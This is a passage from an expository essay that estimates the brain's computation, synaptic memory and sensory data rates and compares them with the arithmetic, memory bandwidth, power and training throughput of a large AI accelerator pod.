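It is still unclear how much detail a brain simulation needs, so Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". They estimated the requirements for two models, one with integrate-and-fire neurons and one that divides each neuron into five electrical compartments. Simulating a human brain with either model would need a large cluster, but no more powerful than xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 GPUs have a theoretical speed of over 100 exaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce the computation needed by several orders of magnitude. Neither model could form new memories, because both leave out long-term changes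 at synapses.

Other recent publications rely on Carlsmith or on similar counts. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10¹⁵. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises that number by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is very efficient, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ as the range in the literature.

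*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher estimate. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second and by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike, which gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The paper's second method gives 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But the firing rate in the first calculation is the maximum that the refractory period allows, and the brain does not have enough energy for every neuron to fire that fast. At one spike a second, the same calculation gives 8.6 × 10¹³ to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, slightly below Carlsmith's central figure.

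### What dendrites compute

Firing rates and synapse counts account for perhaps three or four orders of magnitude of disagreement between estimates. Much of the rest concerns dendrites. Simple models treat them as cables that deliver every input to the cell body, where the inputs add up. But real dendrites have their own ion channels and can produce local spikes, so inputs that arrive together on one branch can have a different effect from the same inputs spread over several. In one study of living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

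Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy before he co-founded Anthropic, argued that this need not cost much. Suppose that a neuron has 1,000 inputs, that each addition costs 1 FLOP, and that each non-linear step, whose output is not simply proportional to its input, costs 10. Carlsmith compares a neuron without dendrites to one with ten branches that each process 100 inputs:

No branches: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

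Ten branches: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

A dendritic tree cannot have more of these branches than it has inputs, so even a neuron with the most elaborate tree would take only about 11 times as much computation as a neuron without dendrites.

The weakness of this argument is that it assumes computation for every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's main estimate includes only the spikes that arrive. If 1,000 inputs each carry one spike a second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond, and processing it takes 1 FLOP. If the same neuron has 100 branches and the model recalculates every branch each millisecond, the branches take 1,000 FLOP per millisecond. Dendrites therefore need little computation compared with a simulation that updates everything constantly, but they could multiply Carlsmith's main estimate by a thousand.

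The best-known evidence that a single neuron takes many operations to simulate comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They fed random spikes through 1,278 input channels into a detailed computer simulation of one large neuron from layer 5 of the cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict the cell's voltage and output spikes, millisecond by millisecond. To match the cell accurately, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which explained about 95% of the variation in voltage. When they removed the currents from NMDA receptors, a type of receptor whose response depends on the local voltage and lasts unusually long, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

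Carlsmith estimated the larger network's cost in pairs of one multiplication and one addition. Each layer looks at 35 time steps at once:

First layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million

Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

That is roughly 10 million pairs per simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central estimate. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers proposed a similar figure, 10²¹, in 2015 after modelling the branches of each neuron as part of a small image-recognition network.

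A network that can imitate a neuron sets an upper limit on the arithmetic needed, since a smaller network might do as well. The neuron may also lack some of the network's abilities. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but the hurricane cannot do everything the supercomputer can. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the brain research centre where the three scientists work, compares the neuron to 600 to 900 simple artificial units and leaves the question of how much of this capacity the brain uses to future research. As a direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a living neuron of this type a task such as classifying handwritten digits.

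*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) showed that a smaller network was enough. Its model has internal memory values that fade at different speeds, as many quantities in a real cell do. On the same simulated neuron, the model needed about 53,000 parameters to reach the accuracy that the 2020 study had set as sufficient, compared with about 10 million for the original network. A version that first sums neighbouring inputs, as a dendritic branch might, needed only 8,000.

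If each of those 8,000 parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the neuron requires 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s and a brain of 10¹¹ such neurons requires 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This total is more than a thousand times lower than the estimate based on the first network. It is probably still too high, because most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with about four dendrites each, rather than large cortical cells. Counting only the 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons of the cortex gives 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a little above Carlsmith's main range.

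The results also count against the simplest models. Spieler and colleagues needed around 20 memory values, many more than such models use, and accuracy fell considerably without a non-linear stage to combine the inputs. So the simulated dendrites do compute something, but reproducing it takes far fewer than 10 million parameters. It is harder to establish whether living dendrites do the same, because nobody can yet record all of a neuron's inputs at once.

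Estimates for the brain also depend on whether complicated neurons help it do its job. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes networks built from the same kind of unit. Researchers can change the number of neurons and the number of memory values per neuron separately, so they can test whether many simple neurons can replace a few complicated ones, and with what drawbacks. In some circuits the complexity seems easy to replace. One neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions appears to use its complex biophysics to take logarithms, add and multiply, which a computer can do directly in a few operations.

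Experts disagree about the same evidence because they start from different assumptions. Some start with simple models that have worked and ask for proof that more detail matters, while others want proof that any of the cell's complexity can be left out. Neither side can prove its case yet, so the estimates depend largely on the starting assumption.

### What 121 exaFLOP/s means

The figure for Google's 9,600-chip TPU 8t pod is exact, at 121 exaFLOP/s, but this is its peak speed with 4-bit numbers.

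A floating-point number uses some of its bits for the sign, some for the exponent and some for the digits. The common 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Software makes this usable by storing a scale factor for each small group of numbers. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller and use less energy, so more of them fit on a chip. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the peak speed. If that holds for this chip, the pod's peak at 16 bits, long the usual precision for training, is about 30 exaFLOP/s.

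Speeds measured at different precisions are not comparable. Zanichelli and colleagues list the supercomputer El Capitan at 1.74 exaFLOP/s, but that speed was measured with 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need. The pod is therefore not 70 times as fast as El Capitan at 64-bit work.

Low-precision arithmetic is reasonable for a comparison with the brain. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths, and guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. (*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives the same result as 4.7 *states*, which would be only about 2.2 bits.) Four-bit numbers fall slightly short of the 4.7-bit estimate, and a sum over thousands of synapses needs a running total that is more precise than the individual terms.

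A pod reaches its peak speed only if every arithmetic unit is busy in every clock cycle. In practice, units wait for data from memory or other chips, and some of the work is not matrix arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations, and in large training runs it has typically been between a third and a half. Google says it designed the pod for over 97% "goodput", which is the share of time the system spends making progress rather than recovering from hardware failures, network stalls or restarts. A pod could therefore have 97% goodput but only 40% utilisation.

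### How many brains a pod amounts to

At peak speed and Carlsmith's central estimate, the ratio is:

1.21 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ ≈ 120,000 brains

The table repeats the division for other estimates. The last column uses a more cautious pod speed of 12 exaFLOP/s, which assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

| Estimate for one brain | FLOP/s | Brains per pod, 4-bit peak | Brains per pod, cautious speed |
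|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events, low end | 10¹³ | 12 million | 1.2 million |
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 1.2 million | 120,000 |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 120,000 | 12,000 |
| Synaptic events, high end | 10¹⁷ | 1,200 | 120 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 120 | 12 |
| Seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 0.06 | 0.006 |

The result varies by a factor of ten across the columns and 200 million across the rows. Within Carlsmith's main range, a pod does at least as much arithmetic as a hundred brains, even at the cautious speed. It does less than one brain only if dendrites need as much computation as the highest estimate assumes. Google says its network and software can link up to a million of these chips with little loss of speed. At peak, a million chips would do about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s, equal to six brains at that highest estimate.

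Reading illustrates Carlsmith's point about bricks, that a machine may be able to do one of the brain's tasks with far less computation than the whole brain uses. An adult who reads four words a second takes in about 5.3 tokens a second. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token, roughly 2,000 times the 10¹¹ or so that DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses with its 49 billion active parameters. The brain also sees, keeps the body upright and learns while the person reads, so the comparison does not show that it is wasteful.

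### Arithmetic and the right algorithm

A ratio of 120,000 means that a pod probably has enough arithmetic to run something as capable as a brain, but someone would also have to know what to run. Computing power alone has not been enough even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers published a map of their connections in 1986, and an ordinary computer can simulate that many neurons, yet no simulation behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one of the best attempts, a 2024 model with 136 of the neurons, which reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical.

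Training a model also takes much more computation than running it. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. So a pod that can run thousands of brain-sized models may still be too small to train one quickly.

The usual reply is that AI's abilities have grown with the available computation. Moravec argued decades ago that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI", and the history of neural networks largely supports this. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and V4-Pro, a far more capable model, took about 30 times as much. On this view, nobody has to discover the brain's algorithm, because training can find an algorithm that works.

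This is a strong reply, but besides using more computation, V4-Pro learned from about a hundred times as much text as GPT-3, and researchers had improved the methods in the meantime. More computation helps a learner only as long as it has enough to learn from. Between 2004 and 2024, the speed of leading supercomputers rose about 42,000-fold, but models of the worm improved much less. They mainly lack recordings of its neurons. One group trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 time steps ahead. From how the errors shrank with more data, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

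## Moving data: memory, wiring, power and reading in parallel

An AI accelerator stores most parameters in memory outside its arithmetic units, and moving them to those units often takes longer than the multiplications that use them. A synapse avoids this transfer because it stores its own strength.

### Fetching parameters from memory

Each TPU 8t, the chip in Google's 9,600-chip pod, has 216 gigabytes of main memory beside the processor. According to Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, the chip can read 6,528 gigabytes a second from it, or about 6.5 terabytes (a terabyte is 10¹² bytes). This rate is the memory bandwidth. The chip also has 128 megabytes of faster memory close to the arithmetic units, but that is less than a thousandth of the total. At peak, the arithmetic units do 12.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 4-bit numbers:

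12.6 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 6.528 × 10¹² ≈ 1,930 operations per byte

A byte holds two 4-bit parameters, so the chip could do about 965 operations in the time it takes one parameter to arrive. But a language model uses each active parameter for only two operations per token, so a chip that handled one token at a time would leave its arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows what this does to speed. Its 49 billion active parameters take up 24.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and one chip's memory could deliver that amount 266 times a second. A single text could therefore grow by at most 266 tokens a second, although the arithmetic units could handle about 129,000. (The whole model would need the memory of at least four chips, but the ratio would be the same.)

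The remedy is to use each parameter for many tokens every time the chip loads it from memory. About 480 tokens would keep this chip's arithmetic units busy, and a mixture of experts needs more, because each sub-network receives only some of the tokens. Training can easily supply enough tokens, because the whole text is known in advance. When a model is writing, it adds only one token at a time to each text, so the system has to work on hundreds of texts at once.

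MLCommons, an industry group that runs hardware benchmarks, measured the effect of handling more requests at once on one of NVIDIA's newest systems in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives the results. With five requests at once, the system wrote 804 tokens a second in total, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, the total rose 61-fold to 48,929 tokens a second, but the speed for each user fell to 32, a fifth of what it had been.

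Spreading a model over more chips increases the total memory bandwidth, but the chips then have to exchange results in every layer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, modelled the economics of running language models and found that network delays between chips critically limit output speed. In Epoch's analysis, the speed of generating a single text rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth.

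### Rating chips by more than FLOP/s

If memory and wiring limit speed this much, a chip's FLOP/s can be a poor guide to its performance. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, a report for Epoch AI, Li (2026) therefore includes memory and communication between chips when comparing hardware for inference (running a trained model). According to Nexithon Technologies, Li estimates that NVIDIA's GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of the older H100 but only 2.5 times the FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. The estimate is for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, so the ratio could be quite different for short answers.

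Part of the gain comes from wiring alone. Li puts the capacity per GPU of this generation about 1.9 times higher in a system that links the GPUs in groups of 72 than in one that links them in groups of eight. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li also used chip sales to find that total capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The amount of memory matters as well as its speed. During a long task, a model keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, and if they no longer fit in memory, the chips have to calculate them again. The technology companies WEKA and Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at once with V4-Pro on eight GPUs. With only the GPUs' own memory, 60% of input processing repeated earlier calculations. When they added shared storage for the intermediate results, the same GPUs produced 3.7 times as many tokens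 per hour.

Memory has not kept up with arithmetic in Google's chips either. *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* (Tom's Hardware) calculates that the TPU 8t has 12.5% more memory than its predecessor but 11.5% less bandwidth, even though a pod's peak arithmetic has nearly tripled. Google compensates by using 4-bit numbers, which let the same memory deliver twice as many parameters per second as 8-bit numbers.

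### How much a synapse stores

Calculating how much memory a brain would need on such chips requires knowing how precisely the brain sets the strength of a synapse. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used a natural experiment in the rat hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. Many synapses there sit on spines, small bulges on the dendrites, and stronger synapses have larger spines. Occasionally, one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same spikes and belong to the same cell, so any difference in the size of their spines suggests how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength.

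The researchers used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of tissue 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. They found ten such pairs and added seven from two other rats. The two spines in a pair were almost the same size, with a typical standard deviation of 8.3% of their mean volume. Across all the spines, the volume of the head varied 60-fold. If an observer should be able to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, each size has to be about 17% larger than the one below it:

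number of sizes = log 60 ÷ log 1.17 ≈ 26

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

This is the source of the 4.7 bits that Carlsmith cites. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits, so the threshold matters little. The small sample and the method matter more. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives only 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several mammals, or 4 to 10 sizes.

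A single spike cannot read out all 4.7 bits, because a synapse often releases no chemical when a spike arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculate that averaging out the randomness to 8.3% takes 145 spikes if the synapse responds to half of them, and 1,306 if it responds to a tenth. At one spike a second, that takes 2.4 to 22 minutes. The researchers suggest that chemical processes inside the spine do this kind of averaging when they set its size.

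Multiplying the bits per synapse by the number of synapses also gives only an upper limit on the information stored in synaptic strengths. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could recover that much, whereas a brain has to retrieve its memories through spikes. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) says there is no established theory of how much information a network's connections hold jointly, and develops one for a simple type of memory network.

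Synaptic strengths alone do not record the wiring, meaning which neurons connect to which. *On human nanoscale synaptome* calculates that identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 5 bytes, about eight times the storage needed for the strength of a synapse. Storing one such address for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 500 terabytes. A more efficient code could shorten the addresses, because many connections are between neighbouring cells.

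### The brain's memory in chips

With 10¹⁴ synapses, the low end of the usual range, and strengths rounded up to 5 bits, the calculation is:

10¹⁴ × 5 ÷ 8 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹³ bytes, or roughly 60 terabytes

That would fill the memory of about 290 TPU 8t chips. If each synapse receives one spike a second and the computer reads its strength each time, the reads total about 60 terabytes a second, the bandwidth of about ten chips. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of one chip's peak 4-bit throughput.

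Ten times as many synapses would need ten times the memory and bandwidth. But at Lennie's lower firing rate of 0.16 spikes a second, the bandwidth of two chips would be enough. The calculation also assumes that the computer reads synapse strengths in long, unbroken stretches. Memory is much slower when the values are scattered. Software could do this by storing all of a neuron's outgoing synapses together, although it would then have to add their effects to thousands of cells in different places.

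For a whole pod, the same assumptions give the following ratios. The power estimate comes from the next part of this section.

| Quantity | One brain | One pod | Brains per pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 4-bit peak | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 120,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 60 terabytes a second | 63,000 terabytes a second | 1,000 |
| Memory | 60 terabytes | 2,000 terabytes | 33 |
| Power | 20 watts | about 10 megawatts | 500,000 |

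A pod that can do enough arithmetic for 120,000 brains can therefore store the synapses of only about 33. It is designed for work that uses each stored number many times a second. In this estimate, the brain uses each synapse only about once a second, so it needs far more storage for the same amount of arithmetic. A pod could run many copies of one brain-sized network at once, because the copies could share a single set of parameters, but it couldn't store thousands of different brain-sized networks.

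### Twenty watts and ten megawatts

Electricity limits the size of data centres as much as the supply of chips does, and Google calls it "a binding constraint". A benchmark of NVIDIA's GB300 gives a rough idea of how much power a pod uses. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that the hardware ran 57.5 AI agents per GPU and 61,400 per megawatt. A megawatt therefore powered about 1,070 GPUs, each using a little under a kilowatt. If a TPU 8t also uses about a kilowatt, a pod of 9,600 uses roughly 10 megawatts.

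At its 4-bit peak, the pod would then do about 1.2 × 10¹³ operations per joule. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain does 5 × 10¹³, about four times as many. His main range extends a hundredfold in either direction, so the brain could be anywhere from 1/25 as efficient as the pod to 400 times as efficient.

Much of a chip's energy goes into moving numbers. Gupta and Mugazambi give this as another reason for using fewer bits per parameter, and Google puts the network connections on the same chip as the arithmetic circuits partly to save power. The brain doesn't spend energy fetching a synapse's strength, because the synapse itself stores it. But the brain still has to send spikes along its axons, and those spikes account for a large part of its energy use.

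### How a pod reads

In training, a pod processes many texts at the same time by a method called data parallelism:

1. Software packs the tokens of the corpus into sequences of a fixed length.
2. The training program loads identical copies of the network onto separate groups of chips.
3. Each copy processes different sequences. It then calculates a gradient, which is a list of how much the prediction error would change if each parameter rose slightly.
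4. The chips exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every copy changes its parameters by the same amounts, so that all the copies are identical again before the next batch.

If K copies process equal shares of a batch, they all use the average gradient

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) ÷ K

which is the gradient that one copy would have calculated from the whole batch, apart from small rounding differences. The copies therefore act as a single learner that reads a great deal between one change and the next.

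Even one copy of a large model fills the memory of many chips. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the program stores the gradient and several running averages as well as the parameter itself. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so it needs 26 terabytes, the memory of about 120 chips. A pod could hold at most 80 such copies, and fewer in practice, because the chips also need room for intermediate results.

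Avesani and colleagues estimate the size of a gradient by multiplying the number of parameters by the bytes used for each. At 2 bytes, V4-Pro's gradient is 3.2 terabytes, or about 27 gigabytes for each of a copy's 120 chips. In the usual method of averaging gradients, each chip sends roughly twice its share. Google's TPU 8i, a related chip for running models, has links that carry 2.4 terabytes a second, and at that speed the exchange would take at least 22 milliseconds.

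The exchange is much slower between pods. Gupta and Mugazambi describe a network that joins 134,000 TPU 8t chips and carries up to 47 petabits a second from one half to the other. Divided among all the chips, that is about 44 gigabytes a second each, and at that rate sending the same gradients would take 1.2 seconds. Software can shorten the wait by sending the gradients for one layer while the chips are still working on the next.

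### Why larger batches stop helping

A larger batch lets more chips compute in parallel between exchanges, but it does not always make the model learn faster. The batch is a sample of the corpus, so its gradient is only an estimate. The random error in that estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the batch halves the error. When batches are small, much of each update is noise, and a larger batch reduces the number of updates needed almost in proportion.

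Once the average gradient is accurate, more text barely changes it. The program cannot make up for this by changing the parameters much more at each update, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. After a large change, the best direction may be different. A simple model of the trade-off is

progress per update = maximum progress × B ÷ (B + C)

where B is the number of tokens in the batch and C is the batch size that gives half the maximum progress. The table uses a C of 10 million tokens as an illustration. The real value depends on the model and the text, and usually rises as training goes on.

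| Tokens in the batch | Progress per update, % of maximum | Progress per token, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9 | 91 |
| 10 million | 50 | 50 |
| 100 million | 91 | 9 |
| 1 billion | 99 | 1 |

Increasing the text used in each update from 10 million to 100 million tokens takes ten times as much computation but produces only 1.8 times the progress. Past that point, extra chips save little time because each update has to start from the result of the previous one. A company with a thousand pods therefore could not expect to finish a three-month training run in two hours.

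### Tokens per second

By the rule of six operations per active parameter, each training token takes V4-Pro about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If a pod sustained 30% of its 4-bit peak, it would process:

0.3 × 1.21 × 10²⁰ ÷ (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁸ tokens per second

That is about as much text as 23 million adults could read in the same time, and the pod would process V4-Pro's whole corpus in about three days. With batches of 10 million tokens, it would have to complete 12 updates a second, which leaves about 80 milliseconds for each. Exchanging gradients could take more than a quarter of that time unless it overlapped with the arithmetic.

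Real runs are slower, partly because 4-bit numbers are too coarse for some of the calculations. At 16 bits, 30% of peak would give only about 30 million tokens a second. In a mixture-of-experts model, tokens also have to move between chips that hold different sub-networks, and some chips sit idle when too many tokens need the same one. Many companies also train on fewer chips than a pod has, or on older ones.

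DeepSeek documented one such run for V3, the predecessor of V4, in its 2024 technical report. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on 2,048 of NVIDIA's H800 GPUs, or about 3.1 million tokens a second. The model had 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits. Each GPU processed about 1,500 tokens a second, compared with nearly 13,000 per chip in the pod example. The H800 was a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules.

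Economics also limits how slow a large training run can be. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because hardware and methods improve so quickly that a developer would do better to start later with newer ones. Processing 32 trillion tokens in nine months requires an average of about 1.4 million tokens a second.

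Even DeepSeek's slower rate implies that a machine uses less energy per token than a human reader. If each H800 and its share of the equipment drew a kilowatt, V3 used about 0.7 joules per training token. A person who reads 5.3 tokens a second with a 20-watt brain uses 3.8 joules per token, although the brain does many other things at the same time. Training still takes far more energy in total because the model processes so many more tokens.

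### Hinton's argument about copies

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued in talks and interviews since 2023 that digital minds have a major advantage over biological ones in how they share what they learn. He says thousands of identical networks can each learn from different data, then average their gradients or parameters so that each copy gains from what all the others have read.

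People cannot do this, because every brain has different neurons and wiring. A list of one person's synaptic strengths would be useless in another person's brain. People have to teach each other through language and demonstration, and learners adjust their own synapses until they can do something similar. Hinton also sees a drawback to the digital method, which is that chips use a lot of power to make every copy follow exactly the same instructions. A brain can use cheaper, less exact components because its knowledge never has to run on another brain.

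Chips can exchange data much faster than people can by speaking. Zheng and Meister list speech at about 39 bits a second, averaged over 17 languages. One gradient for V4-Pro, at 16 bits per parameter, is 2.6 × 10¹³ bits. Sending it at the rate of speech would take about 21,000 years, while chips with links like those of the TPU 8i could exchange it in tens of milliseconds.

But most of those bits are not new information. A copy calculates its gradient from parameters that all the copies already share and from the text it just read, so the gradient cannot give the others more information than the text would. If 80 copies split a batch of 10 million tokens, each reads about 94,000 words, which is only around 500,000 bits of information at one bit per character. The exchange saves the other copies the work of processing that text.

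The advantage is still very large. A person would need about ten hours to read 94,000 words aloud at 160 words a minute, while the pod in the example would make 12 such exchanges a second among all 80 copies. Writing gives people a partial equivalent, because millions can learn from the same book at once, but each reader has to work through it individually.

The copies can share gradients this easily only while they remain nearly identical. Two networks that started training from different random parameters may use different units for the same job, and averaging their parameters usually produces a network that does the job poorly. Averaging is impossible for models with different designs. One such model can still learn from another's outputs, which is closer to how a student learns from a teacher.

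Companies also usually keep a model's parameters fixed while customers use it. Thousands of copies may run at the same time, but the information one copy receives in a conversation does not change the others. Copies can exchange messages or notes, but only as fast as each can read and write. To put the new knowledge into the parameters, the company has to collect the conversations and train the model on them.

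## How much data the senses send to the brain

People read for only part of the day, but they see, hear and feel the whole time they are awake, and the senses deliver far more data per second than text does. How much more depends on where one measures it. Estimates for one eye are more than a billion bits per second in the cells that detect light, but only 1 to 100 million in the optic nerve, the bundle of about a million axons that connects the eye to the brain.

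### What the cones can transmit

Each human retina has about 6 million cones, the cells that detect light in daytime, and about 100 million rods, which work in dim light. Zheng and Meister leave out the rods because cones account for almost all everyday vision. A cone does not spike. Its voltage rises and falls smoothly with the light, over a range of about 100 millivolts, and can change about 20 times a second. When the same light falls on the cone again and again, the voltage still varies by about 1 millivolt, which is noise. Information theory has a formula for the most information a noisy signal can carry:

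capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

Power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the ratio is 100², or 10,000:

20 × log₂ 10,001 ≈ 270 bits per second

Six million cones at this rate give 1.6 billion bits a second (1.6 Gbit/s) for one eye.

A cone would reach 270 bits a second only in bright, high-contrast light that changed as fast as the cell could respond. In most scenes the light changes slowly, and neighbouring cones receive similar amounts of it. Together, the cones therefore pass on much less than 1.6 Gbit/s of distinct information.

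### Separating signal from noise

Researchers measure the data rate of a living cell by presenting the same stimulus many times. They attribute the part of the cell's response that repeats to the stimulus and treat the variation between repeats as noise.

Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, did this with the light-sensitive cells of four species of fly. They repeatedly showed each cell the same short sequence of random flicker (50 times in one example) and recorded its voltage. They averaged the responses to estimate the signal, then subtracted that average from each response to get the noise. Finally, they compared signal and noise strength at each flicker frequency and added up the information with the same kind of formula as for the cone.

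In nearly full daylight, each fruit fly cell transmitted about 200 bits a second and each flesh fly cell about 1,130. The flesh fly's cells respond to much faster flicker, and almost half of their information came from frequencies between 100 and 300 cycles a second. A cell's information rate also depended on the brightness of the light. In very dim light, the cells of all four species had nearly the same low rate, probably because so few particles of light arrived, and at random moments.

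Cells that spike need a different calculation. Researchers divide time into short intervals and record a 1 for each interval with a spike and a 0 for each one without. The total entropy measures how much the resulting strings of digits vary over the whole stimulus. The noise entropy measures how much they vary at the same moment across repeats of the stimulus. Subtracting the noise entropy from the total entropy gives the information the cell transmits about the stimulus.

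### Recording from a guinea pig's retina

Koch, McLean and colleagues used this method in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006) on ganglion cells, the neurons whose axons form the optic nerve. They projected videos of natural scenes onto guinea pig retinas and recorded the spikes, either from many cells at once with a grid of electrodes or from single cells. The videos imitated four kinds of motion: jumps of the gaze, the flow of the scene as an animal moves, moving objects, and the tiny jitter of the eye when it looks at one spot. The researchers showed each 20- to 27-second video 60 to 100 times.

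One type of ganglion cell, called brisk-transient, averaged 8 spikes a second. In an interval of 5 milliseconds, such a cell has a 4% chance of spiking, so the most information that interval can carry is

−0.04 log₂ 0.04 − 0.96 log₂ 0.96 ≈ 0.24 bits

or about 48 bits a second. The cell lost 15% of this because its spikes came in bursts, which makes them partly predictable, and another 56% to noise. The remaining 29% is about 14 bits a second, close to the measured average of 13.

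The average information rate ranged from 6 to 13 bits a second across cell types, and depended more on the type of cell than on the kind of motion. Cells that rarely spiked carried more information per spike, up to about 3.5 bits, while the most active cells carried about 1 bit.

The researchers then estimated the total for the whole nerve, which has about 100,000 axons in a guinea pig. Around 6,000 belong to brisk-transient cells, which send 13 bits a second each, or 78,000 together. For the other types, they estimated the number of cells from the area each cell's dendrites cover and how much neighbours overlap. About 30% of the axons belonged to types they had not identified, and they assumed 9 bits a second for each of these. The total was 875,000 bits a second, or 8.75 per axon. Slower cell types supplied 64% of it because there are so many of them.

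The eye may rely on so many slow-firing cells because they can send the same information with fewer spikes, which uses less energy. Koch and colleagues calculate that sending 300 bits a second takes a total of about 140 spikes a second through axons that average 4 spikes a second each, but about 270 through axons that average 40 each.

A human retina has about ten times as many ganglion cells as a guinea pig's. If each axon carried data at the guinea pig's rate, a human optic nerve would carry 8.75 million bits a second, which Live Science rounded to 10 million. This estimate assumes that human ganglion cells behave like a guinea pig's. It also treats every cell as an independent channel, although neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the scene and send some of the same information. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, which probably makes their total too high.

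### Three estimates for one optic nerve

Two other estimates for the human optic nerve differ from Koch's by about a factor of ten, in opposite directions.

| Estimate | Bits per second per axon | Whole nerve | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raichle | 1 | 1 Mbit/s | a stated total, which Raichle attributes to the limited number of axons |
| Koch and colleagues | 8.75 | 8.75 Mbit/s | guinea pig cells during natural videos, treated as independent |
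| Zheng and Meister | 100 | 100 Mbit/s or less | 50 spikes a second at 2 bits per spike |

Zheng and Meister's figure is an upper limit. Particularly strong stimuli can drive ganglion cells at an average of 50 spikes a second, but the types Koch and colleagues recorded averaged only 3 to 8 during natural videos. Even as an upper limit, the figure may be too high, because each spike carries less information when spikes are frequent. If a cell firing 50 times a second used 30% of its capacity, roughly the share Koch and colleagues found, it would transmit about 49 bits a second, and a million such cells would transmit about 49 Mbit/s.

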